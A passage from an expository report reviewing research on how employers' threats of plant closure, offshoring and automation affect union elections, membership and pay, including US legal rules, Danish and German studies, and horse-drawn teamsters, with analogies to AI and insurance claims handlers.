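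Employers may also choose their tactics according to how strong the union looks, which can make simple comparisons of win rates misleading. In an extreme example from *No Holds Barred*, unions won 91% of the elections in which the employer filed formal objections and 46% of the others, because employers file objections mostly after losing. Closure threats come before the vote, but if managers make them mainly when they expect to lose, a simple comparison will understate their effect. Bronfenbrenner suspects that employers increasingly save their harshest tactics for such campaigns. If employers instead make threats mostly where workers are already nervous about their jobs, the comparison will overstate the effect.

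The win rates also leave out campaigns that never reached a vote. For the 1993–95 petitions that were withdrawn after an employer threat, more than half of the organizers said the threat had contributed to the withdrawal.

Employers' groups and their allies have mainly criticized the use of union organizers as sources. In *Organized Labor Concedes*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Sherk (2009) objects that organizers hear about workplace events second-hand and have a motive to blame management when they lose. The Center for Union Facts, which campaigns against unions, called the survey biased. According to In These Times' *In Dubious Battle*, the US Chamber of Commerce said that such studies showed no pattern of coercion.

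Sherk prefers the NLRB's records, which Bronfenbrenner had also collected. Organizers reported threats of some kind in 69% of elections between 1999 and 2003, but the employer settled a charge about threats, or the authorities upheld one, in only 7%. Bronfenbrenner replies that unions file charges in fewer than half of the elections with serious violations, partly because a charge can delay a vote they expect to win. Sherk disputes this reason because a union can ask the NLRB to go ahead with the vote. Bronfenbrenner also argues that employers could not be expected to report their own illegal acts in a survey, and that documents from the campaigns repeatedly confirmed what organizers said.

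Much of this dispute is about how often employers break the law. That matters less for a threat effect, because a lawful warning can also change a vote, and the 7% would not include it. Sherk describes meetings where managers tell workers that bargaining can lower pay as well as raise it and that strikers lose their wages, and says support for the union drops as workers learn this. Sherk regards the meetings as education and Bronfenbrenner treats them as part of a coercive campaign, but both believe that what managers say before a vote affects the result.

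### Low win rates where nobody made a threat

The result most relevant to AI is that when employers made no threat to close the plant, unions won 37% of elections in mobile industries in 1998–99, compared with 58% elsewhere. Bronfenbrenner infers that workers in textiles or electronics did not need to hear a threat because they already knew that companies like theirs moved abroad. A visit from foreign managers or an increase in shipments overseas could be enough to worry them.

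This 21-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but fear of relocation may not explain all of it. Unions win more often in groups made up mostly of women or workers of colour, and *Uneasy Terrain* found far fewer women in mobile industries. Companies in those industries were also more likely to belong to large multinationals. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask workers whether they expected their jobs to move. Bronfenbrenner considered interviewing workers about how the employer's campaign had affected their votes, but thought that fear of reprisals would distort the answers and that a large enough sample would be too expensive.

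If the inference is right, claims handlers who have read for two years that software will replace them may be afraid to form a union even if their managers never mention it. A study comparing them with handlers whose managers did mention it would find little difference, because both groups would be afraid.

Unions also respond by changing which industries they organize. Manufacturing fell from 43% of campaigns in 1993–95 to just under a third in 1998–99, while health care rose from 13% to 26%. UNITE, a clothing and textile workers' union, turned to laundries and warehouses. Workers in the industries that can most easily relocate could lose the chance to unionize before any employer made a threat, and no election survey would record the loss. High win rates can hide this loss. The Center for American Progress reports that unions won 69.8% of elections in 2025, but 59,000 fewer workers voted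 than in 2024, a drop of 42%.

### How often employers followed through

Employers threatened closure far more often than they closed. In the 1993–95 survey, 17 of the 112 employers whose workers had voted for a union, or 15%, later shut all or part of the plant. The first count for 1998–99 included only ten closures among all 407 elections, less than 3%, although less than a year had passed since some of those elections. Five of the ten followed a union defeat, so closures were about as common whether the union won or lost.

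The number of closures rose with time. *Uneasy Terrain* followed up on 193 elections that unions had won and received answers on 156. It puts closures at 12%, but one of its tables lists 12 closures among the 156 campaigns, which is 8%. In the 2016–21 survey, employers threatened closure in 39% of elections and closed in 3%.

These percentages do not show how many threats were bluffs, because most threatened workers voted against the union and their employers never had to decide whether to close. The best test is how often employers that had threatened closure went through with it after losing the vote. The win rates for 1993–95 imply that about 46 of the 112 employers had threatened closure before losing the vote. About 11 of them, roughly a quarter, closed all or part of the plant before a first contract. The same calculation for 1998–99 gives between 13% and 20%, depending on which closure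 figure is right.

Most employers who had made the threat and lost the vote did not carry it out, but enough did to make it worth taking seriously. Suppose a worker expects a union to raise pay by 10%, and would be unemployed for a year if the plant closed. A one-in-eight chance of closure would then cost the worker 12.5% of a year's pay on average, more than the union would add in its first year. Voting no could be sensible for someone who doesn't expect to stay long, even though the threat is probably empty. But some of these plants would have closed anyway, and the worker should count only the extra risk that the union brings.

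Wang and Young (2024), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, use a better method to estimate that extra risk. They compare workplaces before and after union elections, and use the cut-off between winning and losing the vote, to avoid blaming a union for the closure of a plant that was already failing. They find that unionization reduces both employment and a workplace's chance of survival. Firms shift production away from newly unionized sites, and the effects are largest where the employer was probably most hostile to the union. Closure threats are therefore partly true, at least when they come from hostile employers that can move the work elsewhere. An equally good test of the threats themselves would need employers who made them for reasons unrelated to the union's strength.

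### Threats during contract talks

After a union victory, 18% of employers in the 1993–95 survey threatened closure during talks on the first contract. Unions reached a contract in 40% of these cases, 19 percentage points below the overall rate. The 40% is based on only about 20 of 112 campaigns, so it represents about eight contracts.

The 1998–99 follow-up found a much smaller difference. Unions reached a contract in 13 of 22 campaigns with threats (59%) and in 89 of 134 without (66%), and two more settlements among the 22 would have eliminated the gap. In mobile industries the rates were 50% and 61%, but only 14 campaigns there involved threats. *Uneasy Terrain* describes the impact of capital mobility and threats on workers' rights as "devastating," but these contract figures provide little support for that description. The evidence on illegal tactics in general is somewhat stronger,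 as Kallas and colleagues (2023) found in *Breaking the Deadlock* that unfair labour practices delay first contracts.

The threats do not seem to have been honest warnings from struggling companies. Employers made them in 13% of first-contract campaigns at companies in excellent financial condition, 15% at those in good condition and 16% at those in fair condition. None of the few companies in poor condition made one. These figures are based on only 22 threats, so a modest link to financial trouble is possible, but there is no sign of a strong one.

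Union negotiators in the 1993–95 survey said that these threats mainly harmed the quality and scope of the first agreement, because members became less willing to press their demands. This is close to a wage effect, but nobody measured its size. The first contracts from 1998–99 raised average pay by 17% over their lifetime. That figure does not show what the same workers would have earned without a union, or how much more they might have won without a threat.

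By making unions lose elections, a threat might cost the average worker who hears it about 0.6% of pay. This rough estimate assumes that a threat does lower the union's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, that two-thirds of wins lead to a contract, and that a contract raises pay by 10%. It leaves out weaker contracts and campaigns that never began, either of which could matter more.

### The legal line between a threat and a prediction

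US law lets employers argue against a union but not threaten reprisals. The Supreme Court defined the difference in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969). One of the employers in the case, a Massachusetts company that made wire for paper mills, had told its workers that the union would probably call a strike, that a strike could close the plant, and that other unionized firms in the area had shut down. The union lost the election 7 to 6. The Court upheld the NLRB's finding that these remarks were unlawful, because the company had no evidence that the union would have to strike and admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for the other closures.

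Under the *Gissel* rule, an employer may predict the effects of a union if the prediction is based on objective facts and limited to "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control." The employer may also announce that it has already decided to close the plant if workers unionize. If it implies that it might act on its own initiative, for reasons of its own, the prediction counts as a threat.

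This gives employers a reason to be vague. In 1998–99, 40% made veiled spoken threats and 26% made explicit ones, but only 5% put an explicit threat in writing. A vague threat can still be unlawful, because the Court told judges to consider how a remark would sound to people who depend on the speaker for their jobs, but it is harder to prove. Nearly half of the negotiators who filed no charge over a threat during first-contract talks thought their case was too weak.

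The penalties are also light. The employer usually has to post a notice and, if it dismissed anyone, pay lost wages. In the worst cases the NLRB can order the employer to bargain without a new election, but *No Holds Barred* found no such order that survived an appeal. At one company, Abramson, a judge recommended a bargaining order because of threats of closure and job loss, among other violations. Three years later the NLRB ordered a second election instead, which the union lost.

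The NLRB's interpretation of these rules changes with its membership. In November 2024, it banned compulsory anti-union meetings in a case against Amazon. The same month, in a case about Starbucks, it decided to apply *Gissel* to claims that a union would spoil workers' direct relationship with managers. It had treated nearly all such claims as lawful since 1985. A later majority can reverse either decision.

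Under the *Gissel* test, an insurer that told its claims handlers "if you vote for a union, we will replace you with AI" would be making a threat, because buying the software is its own choice. A statement that union wages would make automation worthwhile is less clear-cut. The insurer would need evidence of what the system costs, what it can do and what the union would demand, and even then it would be predicting its own decision. A warning about lost business would be easier to defend if a major client had written that it would switch to a cheaper, automated competitor if prices rose, because the insurer doesn't control the client's decision.

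The rule probably does not cover general forecasts. "AI will do most of this work within three years" does not mention the union, so it is hard to treat as a reprisal for voting to unionize. Managers could repeat it at every meeting before the vote, as long as they did not connect it to the result. The handlers might still conclude that a union would give the company another reason to replace them, or that there is no point in organizing a department that is about to disappear.

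## Employment records on offshoring: union membership and pay under threat

Bronfenbrenner's surveys recorded employers' threats but not what happened to pay. Economists who study offshoring, the movement of a company's work abroad, have good data on wages and union membership but don't know what managers said, so they must infer the threat from how easily an employer could move the work.

### US industries with more jobs abroad

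In an early study, Choi used data on 31 American manufacturing industries from 1983 to 1996. Choi estimated the union wage premium in each industry and year from a survey of individual workers, then compared these premiums with employment at US companies' foreign subsidiaries as a share of the same industry's employment in the United States. Choi used this share as a proxy for employers' outside option, reasoning that a company with factories abroad can more easily shift work there.

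Choi estimated that union members earned 3.1% to 7.6% more in an industry with no foreign employment than in one with the average share, 21%. The association held only for members with no more than a high-school education. Among union and non-union workers together, Choi found no clear association between foreign employment and pay, whereas import competition was associated with lower pay in both groups. Choi concluded that foreign investment affected pay through bargaining and imports affected it through supply and demand.

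Foreign employment is a poor measure of a threat because it counts jobs that already exist abroad. Companies may have moved some of those jobs from the United States, reducing demand for the less-educated union members who used to do them. Their pay could then have fallen without any threat, and an average across all workers could have hidden the loss. Choi checked whether industries with high union premiums later expanded abroad faster, and found that they did not. But Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2017), in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, point out that multinational companies choose their domestic and foreign workforces together. A new product or a lost customer could change both, so Kovak and colleagues relied on changes in tax policy, which companies do not control.

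Choi's measure, average foreign employment, also rose only from 20.6% to 22.4% over the period, which by Choi's estimates would have lowered union members' pay by less than 1%. Employers' options may have grown faster. Burke and Epstein's *Threat Effects and the Internationalization of Production* (2001) reports that the world's stock of foreign direct investment rose from 5% to 16% of world output in twenty years. Epstein noted that even this figure leaves out subcontracting, such as Nike's use of independent Asian factories.

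Epstein also imagines two companies and four towns with the same wages and costs. Both companies invite bids for their factories, which gives the two towns without a factory a reason to offer lower wages and the other two a reason to match them. Pay could fall in both factory towns without either factory moving, and data on foreign investment would show no change.

### Measuring a Danish firm's ability to move work

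Munch and Olney came closer to isolating the threat by using Danish government records, which cover every private firm and the whole workforce from 1999 to 2017. The figures below come from the 2024 version of their paper. Jaerim Choi, who is not the economist who studied American industries, joined them for a version published in 2026.

The records show each person's employer, occupation and hourly pay. They also show who belongs to a union, because members deduct their dues on their tax returns. Customs data list the products each firm imports from each country. Munch and Olney focused on manufacturers with more than 50 employees, which account for about 70% of manufacturing employment.

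Danish employers can hire and dismiss workers about as freely as American ones. Denmark has no legal minimum wage, and about 85% of the workers in the study had at least part of their pay negotiated at their own firm. A firm's ability to move work abroad could therefore affect what its employees earn.

Munch and Olney measured that ability by first identifying the products that a firm was already importing in 1999, or in its first year in the data, and could plausibly have made itself. They then tracked how much of those products the supplying countries exported in later years. ROCKWOOL Fonden's *Danskerne forlader fagforeningerne, når risikoen for udflytning af arbejdspladser stiger* (2024), a summary from the foundation that supported the research, gives the example of a firm that once bought components from Germany. If German producers get better at making those components and export more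 of them, the firm can more easily go back to buying them from Germany instead of making them in Denmark.

Suppose a Danish pump maker's imports in 1999 were 60% German castings and 40% Polish motors. If Germany's exports of castings rise from an index of 100 in 1999 to 150, and Poland's exports of motors rise from 100 to 200, the firm's threat measure rises from 100 to 170 (0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 200). The calculation excludes the firm's own purchases after 1999. Munch and Olney also exclude exports to Denmark, so that Danish demand doesn't affect the measure.

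Two pump makers can face different offshoring threats because Danish firms rarely buy the same product from the same country. The median combination of product and country had only one Danish buyer. Munch and Olney could therefore compare firms in the same industry and year, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as a new production technology.

### Union membership fell as foreign suppliers grew

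Union membership in Danish manufacturing fell from 80.4% in 1999 to 72.5% in 2017. Falling membership within firms that survived the whole period accounted for 6.7 points of this 7.9-point drop, so the decline of heavily unionized firms explains little of it. The average threat measure rose by about 80% over the same years.

Munch and Olney related union membership directly to the threat measure, which economists call a reduced-form estimate. Of their results, this comes closest to isolating the effect of the threat, because a firm's measure can rise even when none of its jobs have moved. But when foreign suppliers' exports grew by 10%, firms' own offshoring grew by about 2.3%, so the estimate combines the effect of the threat with the effect of jobs actually moving. A stricter test would use only firms whose offshoring had not increased.

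The table applies the study's estimates to the 80% rise in the threat.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rise in the threat, 1999–2017 |
|---|---|
| Share of a firm's workers in a union | −0.4 percentage points |
| Chance that a worker who stays at the firm is a member | −0.2 points |
| The same, for a worker who also stays in the same occupation | −0.1 points |
| Hourly pay of union members | −0.9% |
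| Hourly pay of non-members | +2.1% |

The fall of 0.4 points is only about 6% of the 6.7-point decline within firms. Munch and Olney's headline estimate is much larger, with offshoring explaining about a quarter of the decline, or 1.7 points. That estimate refers to work that firms actually moved, as ROCKWOOL Fonden also makes clear. To reach it, Munch and Olney take the fall in membership that accompanied growth in foreign suppliers and attribute all of it to the extra offshoring that this growth caused. They then apply the resulting rate to all of the firms' offshoring, whatever its cause.

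This method assumes that foreign suppliers affect union membership only by causing jobs to move. If workers also leave unions because of the threat of a move, as Munch and Olney argue elsewhere in the paper, the figure of a quarter overstates the effect of the moves themselves and doesn't measure the effect of the threat either.

### Ruling out changes in who works at the firm

Union membership at a firm could fall simply because the firm sends its unionized jobs abroad and keeps the others. Munch and Olney tested this by comparing each worker with the same worker in other years at the same firm, which reduced the estimated effect of offshoring on membership by about two-fifths. Changes in who worked at the firm therefore explain part of the decline, and the rest comes from people who kept their jobs and either left the union or never joined.

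Workers might also have left their union because the firm reassigned them to a less unionized occupation. When Munch and Olney compared only years in which a worker had the same employer and the same occupation, the effect became smaller again. These smaller effects are also less certain. The main calculations treat each year at a firm as separate evidence, although a firm's circumstances change slowly. When Munch and Olney grouped all of a firm's years together, the margin of error for workers who stayed at the firm nearly doubled, and the result was only just statistically significant. The smaller result for workers who also kept their occupation would probably not be significant if the years were grouped this way.

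The pattern across jobs supports the threat explanation. Growth in foreign suppliers had no effect on union membership among metal erectors, who have to work on site, but reduced it among technical sales representatives, whose work is easier to do from elsewhere. The effect was larger in firms that settled all pay themselves. It was no stronger in routine jobs. Since machines have mostly replaced routine work, this is some reassurance that the measure isn't picking up automation.

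The threat of offshoring reduced union membership among workers under 40 but slightly increased it among older ones. Munch and Olney suggest that older workers may have turned to the union for protection, but find this hard to reconcile with the general decline in membership. The decline was also concentrated among people with a university or college education, whereas in Choi's American data the threat was associated with lower pay among the less educated. The two studies measure different things, so both findings could be right, but together they give little basis for predicting which workers an AI threat would affect most.

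The 2024 abstract said the decline was "not driven by" changes in firms or workers. The wording in the 2026 version, by Jaerim Choi, Munch and Olney, fits the numbers better. It says the decline is "not simply due to" such changes and is "consistent with" a weaker bargaining position.

### Members' pay fell behind their colleagues'

When Danish workers joined a union without changing employer, their hourly pay rose by an average of 1.5%. This premium is much smaller than American estimates, perhaps partly because Danish agreements sometimes cover non-members too. The premium shrank where the threat of offshoring grew, but about two-thirds of the decline came from higher pay for non-members. Over the whole study period, the growing threat lowered members' pay by only about 0.9%.

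Munch and Olney attribute the non-members' gain to a productivity effect, in which access to better or cheaper foreign parts makes a firm more profitable and some of the profit reaches its workers. Union members seem to have missed out on this gain. If they would otherwise have received the same 2.1% raise as their colleagues, the threat cost them about 3%, but if they would have received no raise, it cost them 0.9%.

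Differences in education could produce a similar pattern. Among union members, 22% had a university or college degree, compared with 47% of non-members. Hummels and colleagues (2014) had found in *The Wage Effects of Offshoring* that, among Danish workers who stayed in the same job, offshoring tended to raise the pay of high-skilled workers and lower that of low-skilled ones. Munch and Olney tested whether education explained the pattern by letting the effect of the threat vary with education. This reduced the estimated narrowing of the premium by about a fifth, so education probably accounts for only a small part of it.

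They also measured rent sharing, using changes in foreign demand for each firm's exports to identify increases in value added unrelated to its wage policy. At firms where the threat grew more slowly than average, a 10% rise in value added per worker increased union members' pay by about 1% beyond any raise non-members received. Where the threat grew faster than average, the figure was about 0.2%. For the insurer's claims handler, who earns $800 a week, these increases would be about $8 and $2 a week, respectively.

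This result is the most direct support for the bargaining explanation, because the members' own firms were doing better and could have paid them more. But the 1% estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, which many economists treat as weak evidence. Munch and Olney also assign each firm to one group for the whole period, so some other lasting difference between the groups could explain why their members' pay responds differently.

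The study's data don't show whether managers mentioned moving abroad or whether workers knew that foreign suppliers were growing. A union negotiator may have known and settled for less, after which members saw little reason to keep paying dues. Alternatively, managers may have become less generous without anyone outside the boardroom noticing, which would also count as a threat effect.

### Conflicting results from other studies

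Evidence from South Korean factories is similar but more tentative. *The offshoring threat and wage negotiations* combines a bargaining model with plant-level data and concludes that a threat effect on wages "may exist." Charles, Johnson and Tadjfar (2021), in *Trade Competition and the Decline in Union Organizing*, found that US workers held fewer union elections in industries and areas that faced more Chinese imports. They attribute this partly to workers expecting a smaller raise from forming a union, and partly to the greater cost of losing a job where other jobs had become scarce.

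John Ahlquist and Mitch Downey found that the same wave of imports increased union membership overall. According to Stockholm University's summary, *The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization*, Chinese competition reduced unionization within manufacturing only slightly, because unionized producers tended to make higher-quality goods that competed less directly with Chinese ones. The increase came from other sectors. Downey told the American Economic Association that when factory jobs disappeared, the wives and children of less-educated men left low-paid retail work for better-paid jobs in health and education, which happened to be unionized.

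This result is compatible with the Danish one, since Ahlquist and Downey counted members across whole local economies, while Munch and Olney followed people within firms. It means total union membership is a poor guide to whether threats weaken bargaining, because a region could gain unionized nurses while its remaining factory workers accept lower raises. The same could happen with AI if office workers who fear replacement move into unionized care work.

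Actual trade may also affect wages more than offshoring of any kind. Ebenstein, Harrison and McMillan (2015), in *Why are American Workers getting Poorer?*, found that offshoring to China had helped lower US wages, but that trade had contributed much more. For employment rates, computers and the replacement of labour by capital mattered more than offshoring. The wage decline in exposed American jobs therefore had larger causes than employers' threats.

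Simple comparisons of firms mislead because unions can also influence offshoring. Francis Kramarz found that heavily unionized firms moved more work abroad, presumably to escape high wages. If so, firms that offshore a lot will tend to have strong unions, and a comparison will hide any damage that offshoring does to unions. Kjell Erik Lommerud and co-authors argued that a decline in unions can lead to more outsourcing, in which case the comparison exaggerates the damage. In the Danish data, a simple comparison shows almost no relationship between a firm's actual offshoring and its union membership. The relationship appears only when Munch and Olney use the growth of foreign suppliers, which Danish unions and managers could not influence.

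### What a similar study of AI would need

To repeat this design for AI, researchers would need to measure how easily each firm could replace its workers in a way that doesn't depend on the firm's own decisions. They couldn't use whether an insurer has bought an AI system, because a company that is losing money or fighting its union may be quicker to buy one. Nor could they use exposure to AI, because it is much the same for claims handlers at every insurer.

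A study of AI might use software vendors in place of the foreign suppliers. Suppose two insurers ran their claims departments on different vendors' software in 2021, and one vendor later developed an AI add-on that settles simple claims. Its customers could start using the add-on within weeks, while the other insurer would have to replace its whole system. Researchers could measure the threat by the vendor's sales of the add-on in other countries, weighted by how much of each insurer's work ran on that vendor's software in 2021. They could then track the pay and union membership of claims handlers who stayed in their jobs.

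Data for a similar study of insurers would be hard to find, because customs officers record imported castings but nobody keeps a comparable register of business software. The insurers' original choice of vendor could also bias the comparison if those that picked the more innovative vendor were already planning to automate. The Danish method worked because firms depended on different suppliers. If every insurer can subscribe to the same general-purpose AI model, the vendor hardly matters and there is little difference between firms left to study.

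Regulation could provide another source of variation, much as tax changes did for Kovak and colleagues. If a regulator barred AI from deciding medical claims but allowed it for car insurance, the two groups of claims handlers would face different levels of threat for a reason their employers had not chosen. Researchers would also need to know when each insurer first used AI for this work, so they could exclude later data.

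## Studies of workers waiting for automation

Economists studying factory robots, computers and the motor truck have looked for effects that automation has before it arrives. Two of these studies found that the prospect of automation lowers pay or gives employers more power, while a third found that it raises pay. The findings probably differ partly because newcomers can avoid a threatened occupation unless it pays extra, while people already in it may have no equally good job to go to.

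### Lower pay in jobs that machines could do

Arnoud used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey. Arnoud found that wages were lower in jobs that machines could more easily do, and that the threat of automation reduced the return to experience, the extra pay people earn as they spend longer in an occupation. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

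Bargaining theory would predict a lower return to experience if machines mainly replace what experienced workers know. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler with ten years' experience $900 a week and a new one $750, and either could earn $700 elsewhere. The experienced handler has $200 a week of rent to lose, and the new one has $50. If software could apply the rules and exceptions that the experienced handler has memorized, the insurer might hold that handler's pay down to $850 without changing the newcomer's. The return to ten years' experience would then be $100 a week instead of $150.

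The same pattern could appear after adoption, however, if employers already use software that helps newcomers work as well as veterans. The survey covers people's jobs and pay but not their employers' machines, so an easily automated occupation may include firms that automated years ago. Arnoud originally planned to use British records that link workers to their employers, according to a description of Arnoud's 2018 research grant. Those records would have made it easier to separate the effects of the threat of automation from those of adoption. Easily automated jobs may also pay less for unrelated reasons. Many are in factories, for example, where import competition has held wages down.

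Differences between workers can also distort such comparisons. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) studied robots that Dutch firms installed between 2009 and 2020. In its basic comparison, robots lowered pay by 5.4% for workers whose tasks they could do. When it followed the same people over time, the loss was only about 1%. If installed robots had so little effect, the threat of automation alone is unlikely to explain a large wage gap between occupations. But a before-and-after comparison would miss any pay that workers lost before the robots arrived.

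### Robots and routine workers in Germany

Byambasuren's *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (2025) measured employers' power more directly by estimating wage markdowns at German manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018. The markdown here is the revenue an additional worker adds divided by that worker's wage, so a markdown of 1 means that the worker is paid all of that revenue.

The calculation compares how much output depends on labour with the share of revenue that goes to wages. Suppose 1% more labour raises a plant's output by 0.4%, wages are 27% of revenue, and the plant sells its products for 17% more than their marginal cost. The markdown is then 0.4 divided by 0.27 and by 1.17, or about 1.27. Byambasuren found the same average markdown, which means that workers received 79 cents of each additional euro they generated. Workers in routine jobs received about the same, 77 cents.

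To measure the threat, Byambasuren divided the yearly growth in robots in the German car industry among districts in proportion to their share of the industry's workers. A district with 2% of the country's car workers was assigned 2% of the new robots, whether or not any plant there had bought one. Car makers might buy more robots when business is good, and good business could also affect pay. Byambasuren therefore used only the part of the growth that moved with robot purchases in six other European countries, a method economists call instrumental variables.

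For German workers as a whole, the effect of robots on markdowns was almost exactly zero. A clear effect appeared only among routine workers in East German districts where union coverage was below the national median. For them, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by 0.05. At the average markdown for routine workers, that would reduce a worker's share of each additional euro they generate from about 77 to 75 cents. The average German district gained about a quarter of a robot per 1,000 workers each year, so a typical year's increase would have reduced that share by less than one cent.

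In districts with stronger unions, the estimate for routine workers was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In West German districts with weak unions, the estimate was similar to the eastern figure but too imprecise to rely on. The evidence for a difference between weak and strong unions is therefore better than the evidence for one between east and west.

This is thin evidence for a general threat effect. Byambasuren divided workers into twelve groups by type of work, region and union coverage. Even if robots had no effect on anyone, there would be a 46% chance of at least one group showing a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. Byambasuren had reasons to expect the effect in this group, because East Germany has fewer and smaller employers and many people there are reluctant to move west. But alternative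 calculations, some of which also define weak unions differently, give effects from 0.007 to 0.109, and not all are statistically significant.

The wages of these routine workers did not clearly fall. The estimated drop is 0.5% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, well within the margin of error, while the markdown rose by about 4%. Most of the increase in the markdown therefore seems to have come from workers adding more to revenue without a matching raise. Union members in Munch and Olney's Danish study seem to have missed out in a similar way.

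### Was it the threat or the robots?

Byambasuren's measure is based on robots that German industry installed, so it does not capture threat alone. Byambasuren interprets it as mainly a measure of threat because few plants had their own robots (only about 7% of manufacturing plants in 2018). Most of the major car makers are in the west, so workers at an East German parts supplier could know that robots were doing similar jobs elsewhere without having any in their own plant.

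To test this interpretation, Byambasuren used a survey in which plants reported their robots between 2014 and 2018. Growth in robots abroad did not predict which German districts would adopt them, and accounting for adoption barely changed the estimated effect on markdowns. But the effect occurred mostly before 2009, years before the survey's robot data begin. From 2014 to 2018, the estimate for routine workers in the low-coverage East German districts was 0.001 before accounting for adoption and 0.002 afterwards. There was no effect for adoption to explain in those years, and these estimates come from only 77 observations.

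The employment figures suggest that some employers did use the robots, since in Byambasuren's bargaining model a threat that nobody carries out should not eliminate jobs. In the plant-level comparison, one more robot per 1,000 workers in a district was associated with a 2% fall in routine jobs. In the east, most of these losses were in districts with weak unions, where the markdown also rose. Byambasuren notes, however, that among large plants the job losses were clearest in the west and the higher markdowns in the east, which fits a threat better than actual use.

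Robots at other firms can also weaken the bargaining position of workers whose own employer has none. People who lose their jobs to robots compete for the remaining vacancies, and firms with robots can take customers from firms without them. Acemoglu and colleagues found that Dutch workers in replaceable jobs did worse when their employer's competitors adopted robots. Such workers lose bargaining power before their own employer automates, but the cause is actual automation at other firms rather than the threat of it. The German result probably reflects both, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

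### Whether unions increase or reduce the loss

Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were stronger, and Byambasuren found one only where they were weaker. Both could be right if the threat changed different things in the two countries. In Nash's bargaining formula, a better alternative for the employer costs strong unions more, and a worse alternative for workers costs weak unions more. If both alternatives change by the same amount, the wage falls by that amount whatever the union's strength. Which workers lose more then depends on which alternative changes more:

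| Change in the alternatives | Wage loss with a strong union (workers get 80% of the surplus) | Wage loss with a weak union (workers get 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's improves by 10, worker's worsens by 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Employer's improves by 5, worker's worsens by 10 | 6 | 9 |

The first row may fit American workers whose own employer could automate but who could find similar work elsewhere. The second plausibly describes East Germany, where workers who lost routine jobs had few other employers nearby. Neither study measured workers' other job options, so this explanation is still a guess.

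An American union usually negotiates with one employer, which can threaten to automate that workplace. German unions mostly negotiate minimum pay for a whole industry in a region, so one plant's plans have little influence. Clauses that let individual plants depart from these agreements have become common, but an employer with a believable threat is probably still less able to use it in bargaining where the agreements cover a large share of workers.

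Which workers a union represents may also matter. In Byambasuren's model, a firm bargains with routine workers, whom robots could replace, and with workers robots couldn't replace. Suppose all sides have equal bargaining strength and cheaper robots improve the firm's alternative to a deal by €9 million. If the two groups bargain separately, the routine workers lose €6 million. The other workers gain €3 million, because the firm has more left to share with them, and the firm keeps the remaining €3 million. If one union bargains for everyone and the firm's alternative improves by the same amount, each group loses €3 million and the firm gains €6 million. A joint union therefore halves the routine workers' loss but gives the other workers a reason not to join. Byambasuren had no data on union coverage by type of worker and so could not test this.

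Research on past automation gives some support to the idea that workers with more rent (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) lose more. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US automation between 1980 and 2016 eroded workers' rents and narrowed pay differences among similar workers. That would happen if the best-paid workers in each group, who often include union members, lost the most. However, these losses came after the technology was deployed.

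### Extra pay for entering a threatened occupation

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models people who work for two periods, choose an occupation when they are young, and may be unable to leave it later. Everyone knows that a new technology will reduce demand for the occupation, but not when. Nobody bargains, and employers pay whatever wage fills their vacancies.

Suppose other work pays 50 a year. The threatened job has a 30% chance of paying 30 in its second year and otherwise pays 50, so its average pay that year is 44. A newcomer who can't switch later will demand 56 in the first year, so that the two-year total averages the 100 available elsewhere. The extra 6 is the obsolescence rent. Despite the name, it leaves the newcomer no better off on average, because it only offsets the expected loss in the second year.

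The size of this extra pay depends on how easily people can leave. If half of the newcomers could move to other work as soon as the bad news came, and nobody knew in advance which half, the average loss would be 3 and newcomers would accept 53. If everyone could move, there would be no obsolescence rent. Someone who plans to retire after the first year also runs no risk and would accept 50. A wage of 56 should appeal to that person, so a threatened occupation can attract older workers while younger ones stay away.

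Employers pay the extra because too few young people apply at the old wage. Some raise their offers, and others operate with fewer workers. The model therefore predicts that before the technology arrives, pay rises, employment falls and the workforce gets older. When the technology arrives, demand for workers collapses and pay drops below its original level. All workers in the occupation earn the same wage in the model, so those who joined before the threat also receive the higher pay until then.

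### Horse-team drivers before the motor truck

Cavounidis and colleagues tested these predictions on American teamsters, who hauled goods with horse-drawn wagons. In 1910 there were only about 10,000 registered motor trucks in the country, but it was becoming clear that trucks would eventually take over local deliveries. The timing was uncertain because trucks were expensive and needed better roads. The First World War showed their value, and by 1920 there were more than a million.

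| Year | Teamsters | Share of employed men |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% |

The number of teamsters, who drove horses for a living, fell by 17% in the 1910s and by half in the 1920s. Cavounidis and colleagues linked men's records between censuses to see who was entering and leaving the occupation. Men who were 30 in 1920 had become teamsters at about 66% of the rate of men who were 30 in 1910, and those who were already teamsters were more likely to have left. The oldest men were more likely than before to become teamsters and less likely to leave. General labouring, a common job for men before or after they were teamsters, showed no comparable change with age.

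The pay analysis compares teamsters' union wage rates in five large cities with rates in similarly paid trades such as painting and carpentry. By 1919 the teamsters' relative pay was 8.1% higher than in 1913–16. It then fell by 19.8% in one year and stayed below its earlier level.

The rise in pay is weaker evidence than the change in ages. The rise was only marginally significant, and the wage series begins in 1913, when teamsters had probably been expecting trucks for several years. Their relative pay started to rise only in 1917, the year the United States entered World War I. A wartime increase in hauling could have raised it, although Cavounidis and colleagues point out that the amount of rail freight was roughly flat. The army also took young men from driving, but it did the same to the comparison trades. About 250,000 trucks were already on the road in 1916, so the later part of the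 period reflects early adoption as well as the threat.

The workforces in dressmaking and hat-making aged in a similar way. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that the share of young women in both trades fell between 1900 and 1910 as ready-made clothing spread, and that employment then halved in the 1910s. The summary gives no wages for these trades, so they are evidence for the prediction about age, but not for the one about pay.

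### Occupations at risk from computers

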